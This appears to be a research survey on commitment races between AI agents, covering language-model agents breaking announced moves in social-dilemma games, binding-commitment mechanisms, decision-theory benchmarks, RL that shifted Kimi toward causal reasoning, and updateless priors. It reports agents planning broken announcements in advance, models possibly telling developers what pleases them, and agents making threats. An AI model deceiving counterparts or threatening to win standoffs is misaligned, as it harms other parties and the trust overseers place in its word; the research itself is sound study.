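No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude agents kept every announcement in Weakest Link, but announcements in that game need no enforcement, because an agent that expects the others to make full effort does best to make it too. Self-interest does not explain everything. Llama agents mostly kept to their announced catch of about two fish each, when any one of them could have taken five without emptying the lake. In Diner's Dilemma, they broke 98% of their announcements by announcing expensive meals and then ordering cheap ones, which left them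 all better off than the GPT agents, who ordered expensive meals.

Where agents broke announcements most often, they had privately planned more than 90% of the breaches in advance. The prompts may have encouraged this, because they told each agent to maximise its payoff and asked separately what it planned to do and what it would announce. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Qwen broke promises most often, but it still broke only 13% of its 143 explicit promises. The rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to how often agents would break their word in ordinary work.

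Volunteer's Dilemma is the game most like Chicken. A volunteer gets 0. The others get 1 each if anyone volunteers, and everyone loses 5 if nobody does. In the first round, no Claude or Llama agent volunteered in any of the 20 trials, so they all lost 5, even though about 60% of the Claude agents and 98% of the Llama agents had announced that they would volunteer. Unlike agents in a commitment race, these agents reached the worst outcome with nothing binding them to their choices. Over all ten rounds, the average payoff was negative for every model, although any agent could have guaranteed itself 0 by volunteering.

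Experience made some announcements more reliable. In Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke all of their announcements in the first round and 6% in the second. They kept ordering expensive meals but had learned to announce that they would.

Different models also took announcements differently. Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated them as commitments and that Claude and GPT treated them as talk. In Diner's Dilemma, a lone Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Among four GPT agents, it earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37. The gaps lasted for all ten rounds, but they depended on the mix of models. Two Llama agents grouped with three GPT agents earned more than the GPT agents did.

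In a companion experiment in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned each of nine models an announcement and then had them play single-round games. The models departed from the announcement in about 57% of cases, and most of them usually did not acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. Because the models had not chosen these announcements, the result is weak evidence about how they treat their own promises. It does suggest that an announcement already made has little influence on the move a model chooses.

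An agent can't win a commitment race by announcing a hard line if its rivals treat announcements as non-binding. It may succeed against a trusting rival like the lone Llama agent, but it can do that by bluffing. For a real commitment race, agents like these would need something that binds them to what they announce.

### Giving agents a way to bind themselves

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave learning agents a way to make binding commitments. The agents were small systems trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, not language models. In each round, every agent proposes a move for itself, sees what the others have proposed, and decides whether to commit. The agents must carry out their proposals only if all of them commit; otherwise, each chooses its move freely.

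In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it with a probability of nearly 1, and to defect when there was no joint commitment. They also learned to reject any plan under which they would cooperate while the other defected, so a rival couldn't use joint commitment to exploit them. In a public goods game with up to ten players, they accepted more than 99% of joint proposals.

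In each round of another game, one agent can give up 1 so that the other gains 2. Neither would agree to that for a single round. But the agents learned to take turns when Zhu and colleagues let them commit to several rounds at once, and each earned an average of 0.5 a round instead of nothing.

The result depended partly on the training method. Each agent's updates accounted for how its proposals would affect the others' willingness to commit, using either their actual policies or its estimates of them. In some versions, training also penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off. Ordinary independent learners without the commitment option defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. So did agents that could sign contracts to pay each other, because they failed to find a contract that both would accept. Being able to make binding commitments is evidently not enough for cooperation if agents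 don't learn to use them effectively.

Language models can use such devices without special training. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that six recent models consistently defected in one-off social dilemmas. The models cooperated much more when they could agree on payments tied to each other's moves, or hand their decision to a mediator whose plan was public. Most of their stated reasons appealed at least partly to self-interest, which suggests that the models understood how the arrangements could benefit them.

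These results show that learned agents can come to value binding commitments, but not that they would race to make them. Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, an agent that proposes to dare in Chicken is bound only if the other driver agrees to the whole plan, so neither driver can commit alone. The four dilemmas in *CoopEval* also give agents little reason to commit first to a hard line. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, an agent that commits to defecting gains nothing, because a self-interested rival would have defected anyway. To find out whether trained agents race, researchers would have to let them bind themselves without the other side's consent, in a game where the other side does best by giving way.

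## Which decision theory training instils

An updateless agent can stick to a course of action without an external constraint such as a contract or a missing steering wheel. If training instilled updateless choice, a deployed model could act as though it had committed long before it met a rival. Researchers have questioned language models about decision theory, set them puzzles and trained one to see whether its views would shift. Nearly all of this work compares causal with evidential choice, so it provides less evidence about updateless choice than it appears to.

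### One box or two

The usual test is Newcomb's problem. A player sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque one, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. A causal agent takes both, because its choice can't change what the boxes contain. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there.

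In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published DTBench, a set of questions for language models about cases like this. Some questions test ability by asking what causal or evidential theory recommends. Others test attitudes by asking what the model itself would do, or which theory it finds more convincing. Models that scored higher on ability, and on general tests, were more likely to favour evidential answers. A model's overall ability still predicted its attitude to a scenario after the researchers allowed for how well it understood that scenario. This suggests that the pattern is not only due to weaker models failing to work out what evidential theory implies.

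In 2026 the benchmark's developers reported the correlation between models' ability and their dislike of causal answers. It was 0.97 for Anthropic's models, 0.55 for OpenAI's, and about 0.8 for all models together, or 0.78 without Anthropic's. The developers say Anthropic replicated the basic finding in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 and again in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

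Nobody has established the cause. Among Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts attitude as well as ability does, so anything that changed steadily from one release to the next could be responsible. Possible causes include better reasoning and training text from LessWrong, where one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing in a 2013 survey of users. Other companies' models may have acquired the same leaning from training on Claude's output. Models may also be giving whichever answer seems likely to please their developer.

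### The cases that separate evidential from updateless choice

Evidential and updateless agents both one-box, so one-boxing does not show that a model is updateless. The two kinds of agent choose differently only when they have already seen something that resolves the relevant uncertainty.

| Situation | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one | Takes one |
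| Chicken against an exact copy | Dares if it thinks the copy probably won't | Swerves | Swerves |
| Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent and full | Takes both | Takes both | Takes one |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | Refuses to pay | Refuses to pay | Pays |
| Chicken against a rival who has visibly thrown out the wheel | Swerves | Swerves | Depends on its prior |

The last row matters most for commitment races, but DTBench provides little evidence on it because its questions mostly cover cases like those in the first two rows. In one count of the questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully side with evidential theory, evidential and updateless theories agreed on 13 and disagreed on only two. The developers say they hope to add questions about how updateless a model is.

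Models give a clearer answer when asked directly. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100 when asked for the correct theory. Under that theory, developed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent treats its choice as the output of a function that predictors and copies may also be computing. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) endorses taking one box even when both are transparent, so the theory behaves like updateless choice in such cases.

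In an informal test of Newcomb's problem in early 2026, leading models from seven companies all took one box. The tester then cut the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is then worth about $991 on average and two-boxing about $1,010. Causal, evidential and updateless agents should therefore all take both boxes, unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing. Grok calculated roughly the same averages and still took one box. A model that does this may have learned that one-boxing is the approved answer without learning the reasoning that usually supports it.

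Wording can also change a model's answer. In another informal test, Fable 5 took both boxes under the ordinary prompt and one box when told to disregard what most philosophers think. These tests are small, but they suggest that a hundred identical answers to one question may not reflect a settled way of choosing.

### What rewards teach a learner

A model gets its decision theory partly from human writing and partly from reinforcement learning. The effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether other agents respond to the model's individual acts or to its general policy.

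Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied value-based learners, which estimate the reward each act brings and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the other box holds 5. The predictor knows the learner's policy but not what it will do on a given occasion. If the learner takes only the opaque box with probability *p*, the predictor fills that box with probability *p*.

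One-boxing then has an average reward of 10*p*, and two-boxing 10*p* + 5. Two-boxing is better by 5 at every value of *p*, so the learner does it more often. But the policy as a whole averages 5 + 5*p*, which falls as the learner one-boxes less. It ends up with an average reward of 5, when always one-boxing would have given it 10.

Bell and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, these learners can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning that every act it uses is a best act for a learner that has that policy. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in their version of Newcomb's problem. Sometimes the learner can't settle. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose moves with the same probabilities as the learner, and where the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning, learners kept switching between moves in ever longer cycles.

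Their motivating example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen and treat it the same either way, so the careful days go better and the car learns to be careful. Once many such cars are on the road, people start cutting in front of them because they have learned that the cars always give way. Bell and colleagues cite reports of people bullying timid self-driving cars. The car's random trials correctly compared the effects of careful and aggressive driving, but didn't measure the harm from being known to be careful.

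The theorem applies directly to Chicken. Against copies with the same policy, a ratifiable policy is one that forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. With the payoffs used here, the ratifiable policy is to dare one time in twelve, which earns slightly less than always swerving would.

Now suppose that rivals know how often the learner dares and respond in their own best interest. If it starts out daring more than one time in twelve, they swerve. Daring then yields 4 and swerving 3, so it learns to always dare. If it starts out daring less than one time in twelve, rivals dare, and it learns to always swerve, for a payoff of 1. Both habits are ratifiable. The same training method can therefore produce a driver that behaves as if committed or one that rivals can exploit, depending on how often it dared at the start.

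Other training set-ups favour one-boxing. If the predictor foresees the act itself with 90% accuracy, one-boxing earns 9 on average in the version above and two-boxing earns 6, so an ordinary learner takes one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports a consistent result, with simple learners in Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma settling on the acts with the highest expected reward. Bell and colleagues also describe earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies instead of single acts. These learners usually settle on the best policy they consider, as evidential theory recommends. A company that deploys two versions of an agent and keeps the one that earned more is also selecting between whole policies.

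Who gives the reward also affects which decision theory training instils. Oesterheld (2019) analysed an agent that seeks a high score from an overseer, who scores the agent's action by its expected value. Depending on the situation, the agent's behaviour reflects either its own decision theory or the one the overseer uses to calculate expected value. A model could thus learn to one-box because its graders approve of it, while using causal decision theory to pursue their approval.

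### Training Kimi against copies of itself

Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model's behaviour directly and which Bell and colleagues did not study. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment that used one of these methods to further train Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma, played against another instance of itself. Oesterheld and his co-authors had asked in 2024 whether such training would make a model favour causal decision theory even on abstract questions.

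In one version, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold the standard price or slash it. If both hold, each gets 1. If both slash, each gets 0. If only one slashes, that stallholder gets 2 and the other loses 1. Whatever the other does, a stallholder gets 1 more by slashing than by holding. But a model that holds with probability *p* averages *p* against copies of itself, so its best policy against them is always to hold.

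For each prompt, Kimi produced 16 answers, and the experimenters scored each by its average payoff against the other 15. Suppose eight answers hold and eight slash. An answer that holds meets seven others that hold and eight that slash, so it averages (7 − 8)/15, or −1/15. An answer that slashes meets eight that hold and seven that slash, so it averages 16/15. The group's average is 1/2. Training reinforces answers that score above the group average and weakens those that score below it, so in this case it reinforces slashing and weakens holding.

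The same thing happens when nearly all the answers cooperate. If one answer slashes and the other 15 hold, the slasher scores 2, each holder scores 13/15, and training favours the slasher. If all 16 hold, no answer beats the average and nothing changes. As slashing spreads, the average payoff falls towards 0, even though each training step rewards the highest-scoring answers.

Scoring every answer against all the others made the effect observable with fewer resources and less noise. If a group of four answers were actually split into pairs, the two cooperators might be paired together by chance, leaving the two defectors to face each other, and training would then reinforce cooperation. The experimenters expected other scoring methods to change the speed and stability of learning but not its direction.

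The prompts did not use words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game. In a sample from the first step of training, it began by arguing that cutting its price would earn more whatever the other stallholder did. It then reasoned that an identical model would reach the same conclusion it did, and it held its price.

After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory when asked for the correct theory, over 1,000 samples. Of its answers to DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 moved from agreeing only with evidential theory to agreeing only with causal theory and two moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had been purely evidential. Only three of the 24 concerned a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, while seven involved a predictor and three were abstract, so the change extended well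 beyond the game Kimi had practised. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the ability questions correctly, so it had not simply forgotten what evidential theory says.

Kimi's new opinion was not very stable. Before training, it never agreed in 20 attempts that cooperating with a copy is irrational. Afterwards it agreed 18 times. Yet when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in this game, it answered "no" all 20 times before training and all 20 times after. Its written reasoning suggests that the mention of LessWrong led it to favour cooperation again.

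The experimenters claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They chose a very simple setting, designed to make the effect easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that companies train their models on direct copies of the game. More varied multi-agent training might push models towards causal reasoning more weakly and less consistently, though companies might do far more of that training. Developers might be able to override the effect by training models to have the attitudes they want. Nobody has a good estimate of how large the effect is in the training of commercial models.

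### Whether a better reasoner would correct itself

A capable model that reasons causally might notice that this loses it money against predictors and copies, but it would only partly correct its reasoning. If it could correct it fully, it would hardly matter that training had first instilled causal reasoning.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) works out how a causal agent would rewrite itself if it could. Suppose it is Monday, and the agent will face Newcomb's problem on Tuesday and again on Friday. The predictor studied the agent on Sunday for Tuesday's game and will study it on Thursday for Friday's. The agent should rewrite itself to take one box on Friday, because this will cause the predictor to fill the box. But it would resist a rewrite that made it take one box on Tuesday, because no change made on Monday can affect what the predictor saw on Sunday, and so, by causal reasoning,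 the rewrite would only lose it $1,000.

People in the field call the rewritten agent "son of CDT", after the initials of causal decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* counts the need for rewriting against the causal theory, since an agent following a correct theory should have no reason to abandon it. Defenders of two-boxing reply that taking both boxes gives more money than taking one, whatever the predictor has done. A causal agent that accepts this reply has no reason to close the remaining gap, however intelligent it becomes.

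Three of DTBench's developers conclude that an agent will not necessarily correct its attitudes to decision theory, because it judges any proposed change by the theory it already holds. A causal agent that shapes its successors will want them to be causal in the same way. The developers think other theories can become entrenched too. Early AI systems might also pass their views on to people, few of whom have firm opinions about decision theory.

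The finding that more capable models favour causal decision theory less isn't clear evidence against this argument, because it compares models with different training rather than following one model as it reflects. The argument also doesn't imply that causal agents would stay easy to exploit. A causal agent that can rewrite itself would do so to resist exploitation by rivals that haven't yet studied it, but it would remain exposed to those that have. This gives it a reason to act quickly, since more rivals may study it while it waits, and it can't change the expectations they have already formed.

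### From a stated theory to a game of Chicken

If a model says functional decision theory is correct and acts on it, its play is easiest to predict against an exact copy of itself, where it swerves for the same reason as the evidential agent described earlier.

The prediction is weaker when the players' reasoning is less closely linked. A rival from another company may reason quite differently, and then an agent can favour functional decision theory and still dare or defect. So when six recent models defected in the one-off dilemmas of *CoopEval*, they weren't necessarily acting against that theory.

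Evidential agents may also fail to swerve against their own copies. If an agent knows from its record that its model dares 5% of the time, its own choice gives it no new evidence about the copy. Since 5% is below the threshold of one in twelve, it dares, just as a causal agent would. The Kimi experimenters make a similar point about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even substantial uncertainty about itself may not make an evidential agent cooperate. With the stallholders' payoffs, an agent that thinks every rate of cooperation from 0% to 100% is equally likely expects 1/3 from holding and 2/3 from slashing.

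An agent's preference for updateless choice does little to determine whether it swerves for a rival who has already thrown out the steering wheel. An updateless agent drives on if its prior is that 90% of such rivals would have checked its policy first, and swerves if its prior is 60%, because the threshold is about 79%. Two agents with these different priors could give the same answer when asked which decision theory is correct.

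A preference for causal decision theory would not make a model safe from commitment races either. A model that acted on it would be both a bully and a coward in Kokotajlo's sense, because it would threaten others when it expected them to give in, and would itself give in to credible threats. Training models towards causal choice would make them less likely to be updateless, but their rivals would gain more by committing early.

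## Which prior an updateless learned agent would use

An updateless agent compares whole policies and picks the one with the highest value of

*U*(π) = Σ *P*(*o* | π) × *u*(*o*)

The sum runs over every possible outcome *o*, where *u*(*o*) is the value the agent assigns to *o* and *P*(*o* | π) is the probability its prior gives to *o* if the agent follows policy π. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, use a formula of this kind and note that different decision theories would calculate *P*(*o* | π) differently. The agent keeps the same *P* permanently, whichever version it uses.

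Suppose two such agents play Chicken, and each has a prior that gives the other a 95% chance of swerving. Daring has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 10 = 3.3, and swerving has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.9, so both dare and each loses 10. As in DiGiovanni's example of two updateless agents, each applied the formula correctly but was 95% sure of something false. If each had put the chance of a daring rival at 10% instead of 5%, both would have swerved and received 3 each.

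Either agent could have adopted a policy of swerving if it saw the other commit. But if the agent's prior gives high probability to rivals who would look for such a policy and exploit it, the formula rules that policy out. So the prior determines not only what the agent expects but also which later discoveries can change its actions.

### What learning costs

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) described a trade-off between learning and strategic advantage. An agent that responds to what its rival does can always avoid a crash, but the rival can use those responses to steer it. The agent can prevent this by not responding, but then it has to rely on its initial beliefs. Even thinking about the rival counts as learning, so an agent that notices this after three seconds of thought may decide to commit before thinking any further.

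The trade-off also arises with mathematical facts. Suppose Omega plays counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks the player for 100. If it is odd, Omega pays 1,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid had the digit been even. (To show that it didn't choose a digit it knew was even, Omega can ask the player for a random number before explaining the game.) A player who hasn't worked out the digit gives each case a 50% chance, so a policy of paying has an expected value of 450, as it did with the coin.

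If the player then works out that the digit is even, it learns that the other case was impossible all along. A player who acts on this knowledge refuses to pay. One who expects to play the game therefore has a reason not to let the digit affect its choices, although knowing mathematics helps with almost everything else. Soto pointed out that there would be no conflict if the player knew exactly where the digit would be useful. If the player needed it only for a television quiz, it could work out the digit then and forget it afterward. But agents rarely know in advance which facts they will need, or which ones will weaken their position.

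Soto explained why it doesn't work for an agent to learn everything first and then decide which facts to use. Suppose the player has found that the digit is even and is deciding whether to use that fact. Ignoring it would cost 100 and gain nothing, so the player uses it and refuses to pay. Omega can predict this, so it would not have paid if the digit had been odd. The player avoids this problem only if its rule for ignoring the digit doesn't depend on what the digit is. It would have to judge that rule from its earlier state of ignorance, as an updateless agent does.

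An updateless agent can still rely heavily on evidence. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates this with a mugging in which Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. Omega first lets the player watch some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what the player would do after seeing those particular tosses, then with the stakes used here the player should pay when the chance of heads is below 10/11. The player therefore pays after eight heads in a row, when the chance is 9/10, but refuses after ten, when it is 11/12. But if Omega bases its payment on how often the player would pay across all the practice tosses the player might have seen, the player should ignore the tosses and always pay.

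So the agent should use evidence to the extent that those predicting it have taken the same evidence into account. In Chicken, the agent would need to know how its rival formed its expectations of the agent, and the agent's beliefs about that also come from its prior.

### Where a trained system's prior could come from

In puzzles like these, whoever writes the puzzle supplies the probabilities. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) asked how a real agent would get the right ones. There are at least four candidates for a trained system's prior: the distribution of its training data, its beliefs when training ends, its beliefs at the start of a task, and an idealised prior that it arrives at by reasoning.

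The training distribution is a natural choice because training already resembles the updateless calculation. Reinforcement learning usually optimises a policy's average reward over many episodes. The policy with the highest average is also the updateless one if the frequency of each kind of episode serves as its probability. Suppose 95% of a model's practice rivals in Chicken swerve. By the calculation above, daring then earns more on average, so training favours it. If another company trains its model against similar rivals, the two models will crash when they meet, even if neither has reasoned about commitment.

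But this is updateless choice only in a limited sense. Training may select a policy from an earlier standpoint without teaching the model to choose policies that way when it meets something new. Most training methods also reinforce separate acts instead of comparing whole policies, which is why Bell and colleagues' learners took both boxes. Suppose a model plays counterfactual mugging thousands of times against an Omega that knows how often the model pays. If the model pays with probability *p*, it averages 450*p* per game, so it would do best to pay every time. But it decides whether to pay only when the coin lands heads, and then paying earns 100 less than refusing. When the coin lands tails, the model doesn't act, so any reward it gets can't reinforce paying. A method that reinforces whichever acts earned more will therefore teach the model to refuse.

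It is also unclear which training data should count toward the prior. A language model is trained first on a large body of text and then on tasks, and there is no agreed way to weigh a novel about a standoff against a simulated negotiation. Both may be poor guides to the rivals the model will meet, many of which may be newer than its training data.

The model's beliefs at the end of training are easier to date, because its weights stop changing then. But a network doesn't contain a list of probabilities, and its answers to questions about decision theory can change with the wording. It might treat a rival as 5% likely to dare in one conversation and 20% likely in another, and those estimates fall on opposite sides of the one-in-twelve threshold.

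By the end of training, the model has also learned many facts that an updateless agent might have preferred to keep out of its prior. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a similar difficulty with an idealised learner that favours simple patterns. The digits of pi follow a simple pattern, so once this learner has seen the first digits, it can predict distant ones well, even if it doesn't know the axioms of arithmetic. It therefore has no useful earlier state of ignorance about the distant digits that could serve as its prior.

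Taking the prior from an earlier stage of training might be worse. Demski and colleagues call the early beliefs of an agent that is still working out the consequences of what it knows "terrible". They are referring to logical induction, the theory of mathematical uncertainty mentioned earlier. A half-trained network is a different kind of system, but its beliefs are also a poor basis for lasting commitments.

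A model could instead treat its beliefs at the start of a task as its prior. These would reflect the operator's prompt, which might describe the rival and so settle whether the agent drives on or swerves. This gives the operator a great deal of control, but the rival may also gain some by announcing its commitment before the task begins, since the agent will start out knowing of it if the operator puts the announcement in the prompt. It is also unclear when a task begins, because an agent might keep notes for months, or hand part of a negotiation to a new copy of itself whose instructions already contain what the first copy has learned.

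Finally, a capable model might try to work out which prior it *ought* to have had. It could prefer simpler hypotheses, for example, or treat every hypothesis as equally likely. These principles don't always give a clear answer. If the model divides rivals into normal and reckless ones and treats the two kinds as equally likely, a rival has a one in two chance of being reckless. If it divides the reckless ones further into angry and careless, and treats all three kinds as equally likely, the chance is two in three. Two models could therefore share a principle and still disagree about rivals. Working out an ideal prior also takes a lot of thought, and along the way the model may learn the very information it was trying to keep out of its prior.

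If a present-day language model reasoned updatelessly, it would probably have to estimate probabilities while working on the task. Its effective prior would then combine what it learned in training with information from the prompt. Nothing would ensure that it made the same estimates next time, so it might follow an updateless rule within each task but not a single policy across tasks.

### When a new possibility comes to mind

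A prior can give a possibility too little weight or omit one that the agent has never thought of. Macé and colleagues worried that early AI systems might make commitments while their priors still had such omissions. They call an updateless agent closed-minded if it sticks to its plan after thinking of a new possibility. An open-minded agent instead considers what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of that possibility, and follows the policy that is best under that prior.

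They illustrate the difference with a game of Chicken in which a predictor foresees Alice's policy perfectly and moves first. Alice sees its move before choosing hers. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor makes the best move for itself given Alice's policy, so it swerves if she would dare whatever it does. A crazy predictor always dares.

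If Alice knows about both kinds, her best policy depends on the chance *c* that the predictor is crazy. Always daring is worth −10*c*. Swerving whenever the predictor dares is worth −1, because a normal predictor will take advantage of that policy. Always daring is therefore better if *c* is below 10%. With the payoffs of 4, 1 and −10 used earlier, the threshold would be 3/14, or about 21%.

Now suppose it has never occurred to Alice that a predictor might be crazy. She plans to always dare and is certain that the predictor will swerve, but it dares. She realises only then that it might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she dares anyway and they crash. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given this at the start. If she settles on 50%, always daring would have been worth −5, so she swerves and gets −1.

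An agent that updates in the ordinary way will swerve however rare crazy predictors are, because it sees that this predictor has already dared. By contrast, an open-minded Alice who decides that *c* should have been 5% will still dare, because that policy was worth −0.5 at the outset, even though she can now see that she will crash. So although open-mindedness protects her from a possibility she overlooked, she can still crash because of one she considered and wrongly thought rare.

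It also makes her easier to exploit. If a normal predictor foresees that Alice will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, it can dare in order to make her think of them. She then gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by being closed-minded. She could refuse to revise her policy whenever revising it would let others exploit her, but in this game that means always daring, which is worth −5 by her revised prior. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy by its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation, and they would rather accept the exploitation.

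Kokotajlo doubted that this would end commitment races, because if surprising behaviour makes others revise their priors, agents have a reason to rush to surprise each other. One reply was that Alice would also have wanted to swerve if she had known about crazy predictors from the start, so learning about them late leaves her no more exploitable than a fully informed agent. Kokotajlo answered that someone who gives in to ordinary threats could offer the same defence. He granted that influencing a prior might be harder than influencing an agent that updates on everything, because a threat the agent had already thought of would not change its prior.

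Language models have read about many reckless drivers and stubborn negotiators, so familiar threats are unlikely to surprise them the way Alice's predictor surprised her. Macé and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a rival has made a commitment based on an idea of fairness that the agent has never considered. Models from different companies might well surprise each other in this way.

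An open-minded agent may also have reasons to become closed-minded. Reconsidering its policy takes computing time and could lead it to beliefs it now rejects. A closed-minded policy may be easier for rivals to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. An agent that expects this advantage to matter is again under pressure to commit to a policy early.

### How long to keep an old prior

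Demski's defence also covers possibilities that an agent has already thought of. In one example, Omega returns every week and asks the player for 100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid the player 10,000 for each week in which the player would have paid the 100. If the bargain is worth accepting once, an updateless agent with a fair-coin prior accepts it every week forever. Demski suspected that many people would feel foolish by the hundredth week, after paying 10,000 to benefit a world that never existed.

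A broad prior might also include Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update on everything. If the agent initially gives Lizard World a probability of only 1%, a reward of more than 44,550 is enough to make it refuse Omega's single offer on Earth, which is worth 450 with the usual stakes. The agent still refuses after discovering that it lives on Earth, because it keeps judging its policies by the original 1%.

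A commenter objected that ordinary agents can have odd beliefs too, for example that a god will reward them after death for never eating apples, and that both kinds of agent need a sensible prior. Demski replied that an ordinary agent can at least drop some of its odd beliefs when it sees evidence against them. Evidence can't reduce the weight that an updateless agent gives to the lizards.

Demski's suggested remedy is for the agent to choose policies using the beliefs it held some time earlier, so that it eventually takes every fact into account. If it took ten weeks to absorb the result of Omega's coin toss, it would pay for ten weeks and then stop. In Chicken, it could hold out against a newly committed rival for a time and give way later. A rival that knew the delay could commit earlier or wait longer, so the right delay would depend on how patient the agent's rivals were.

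Soto objected that an agent can't tell in advance which updates are safe, since others may punish it for any of them. Demski thought the agent could get some of the benefit of both approaches by accepting Omega's offer only some of the time. Soto answered that this just means learning in some cases and not in others, and that in each case the agent has to give up one of the two benefits.

*Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) makes a more concrete proposal, in which an agent's hypotheses bargain with each other. The motivating example is an AI that thinks people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies. Making rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and making puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Finding out which they value and making that has an expected value of 95. But suppose people care just as much about how much of what they value the AI would have made if they had valued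 the other thing. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, or 100 on average, while finding out is still worth 95. An updateless AI would therefore make rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

Under Demski's proposal, each hypothesis is guaranteed at least what it would get if the AI updated normally. The AI then looks for the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that level. This amounts to replacing the AI's honest prior with a "fair" one, so that the AI can't completely ignore any hypothesis. A commenter thought rainbows were the right choice in the example, since both hypotheses place value on what happens in both cases and rainbows are easier to make. Demski replied that people's true values might differ from their best estimate of them, and that a policy of always making rainbows would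 be a disaster if people turned out to value puppies.

The proposal does little to help an agent hold firm in Chicken. Suppose the agent thinks its rival may be either normal or crazy, in the sense used by Macé and colleagues. If it updates normally, it swerves whenever the rival dares, and gets 1 against either kind. By always daring, it would get 4 against a normal rival but −10 against a crazy one. The proposal would therefore reject always daring, because the gain if the rival is normal can't compensate for the loss if the rival is crazy. The agent still swerves for every rival that has dared. Demski noticed the same obstacle in counterfactual mugging, where the gain in one world can't compensate for the payment in the other.

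### Updating on computations but not on observations

Another proposed compromise is that an agent updates on what it works out but not on what it observes. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so it could make its commitments carefully. It would still pay in ordinary counterfactual mugging, where it learns the result by looking at a coin. It would refuse in the version that uses a digit of pi once it had worked out the digit, but such games may be rare. If the agent saw one coming, it could bind itself another way, such as by building another agent that would pay.

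Soto first objected that the line between computation and observation may not be sharp, a point that goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine. A supporter answered that the line is clear enough for an agent with a defined prior and a defined channel for observations. Trained systems may have neither. When a language model gets a digit of pi from a calculator, it reads the result as new text, just as it reads a message from a rival. When it recalls the digit from its weights, it is using something it observed in training.

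In a commitment race, the proposal could also make an agent respond to the same fact differently depending on how it learned it. If the agent sees a rival throw out the steering wheel, that is an observation, and the agent may ignore it. If the rival instead publishes its program, and the agent runs it and finds that the rival will dare, the agent has learned this by computation and will swerve. Publishing a program would then threaten such an agent more effectively than throwing out a wheel.

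Soto also objects that an agent that refused to update on its computations could exploit agents that did update. Updating would be safe if every agent did it and none took advantage of the others, but some agents may commit to exploiting others before they have thought much. An agent that planned to protect itself with a separate commitment would have to choose that commitment early, with the same poor beliefs. Kokotajlo thought that refusing to update on observations might reduce the problem somewhat, but he expected races to continue in the agents' reasoning, since they would still gain by committing before they had worked out what others would do.

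### Whether an agent trusts its later selves

An updateless agent may have less reason to bind itself if it expects its future choices to be good by its current standards. Demski and colleagues study when this holds. They say an agent at one time trusts itself at another if, given the chance, it wouldn't want to change how it chooses at that other time.

An agent that chooses its entire policy at once provably never does strictly better by rewriting itself than by leaving itself alone, assuming the world is fair. Here, "fair" means that an agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour. A rival in Chicken might break this assumption by giving way only to agents that have visibly altered their own code, and not to agents that would behave identically without doing so. Even an updateless agent would then have a reason to alter its code, because its confidence in itself is of little use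 in a race if its rivals don't share it.

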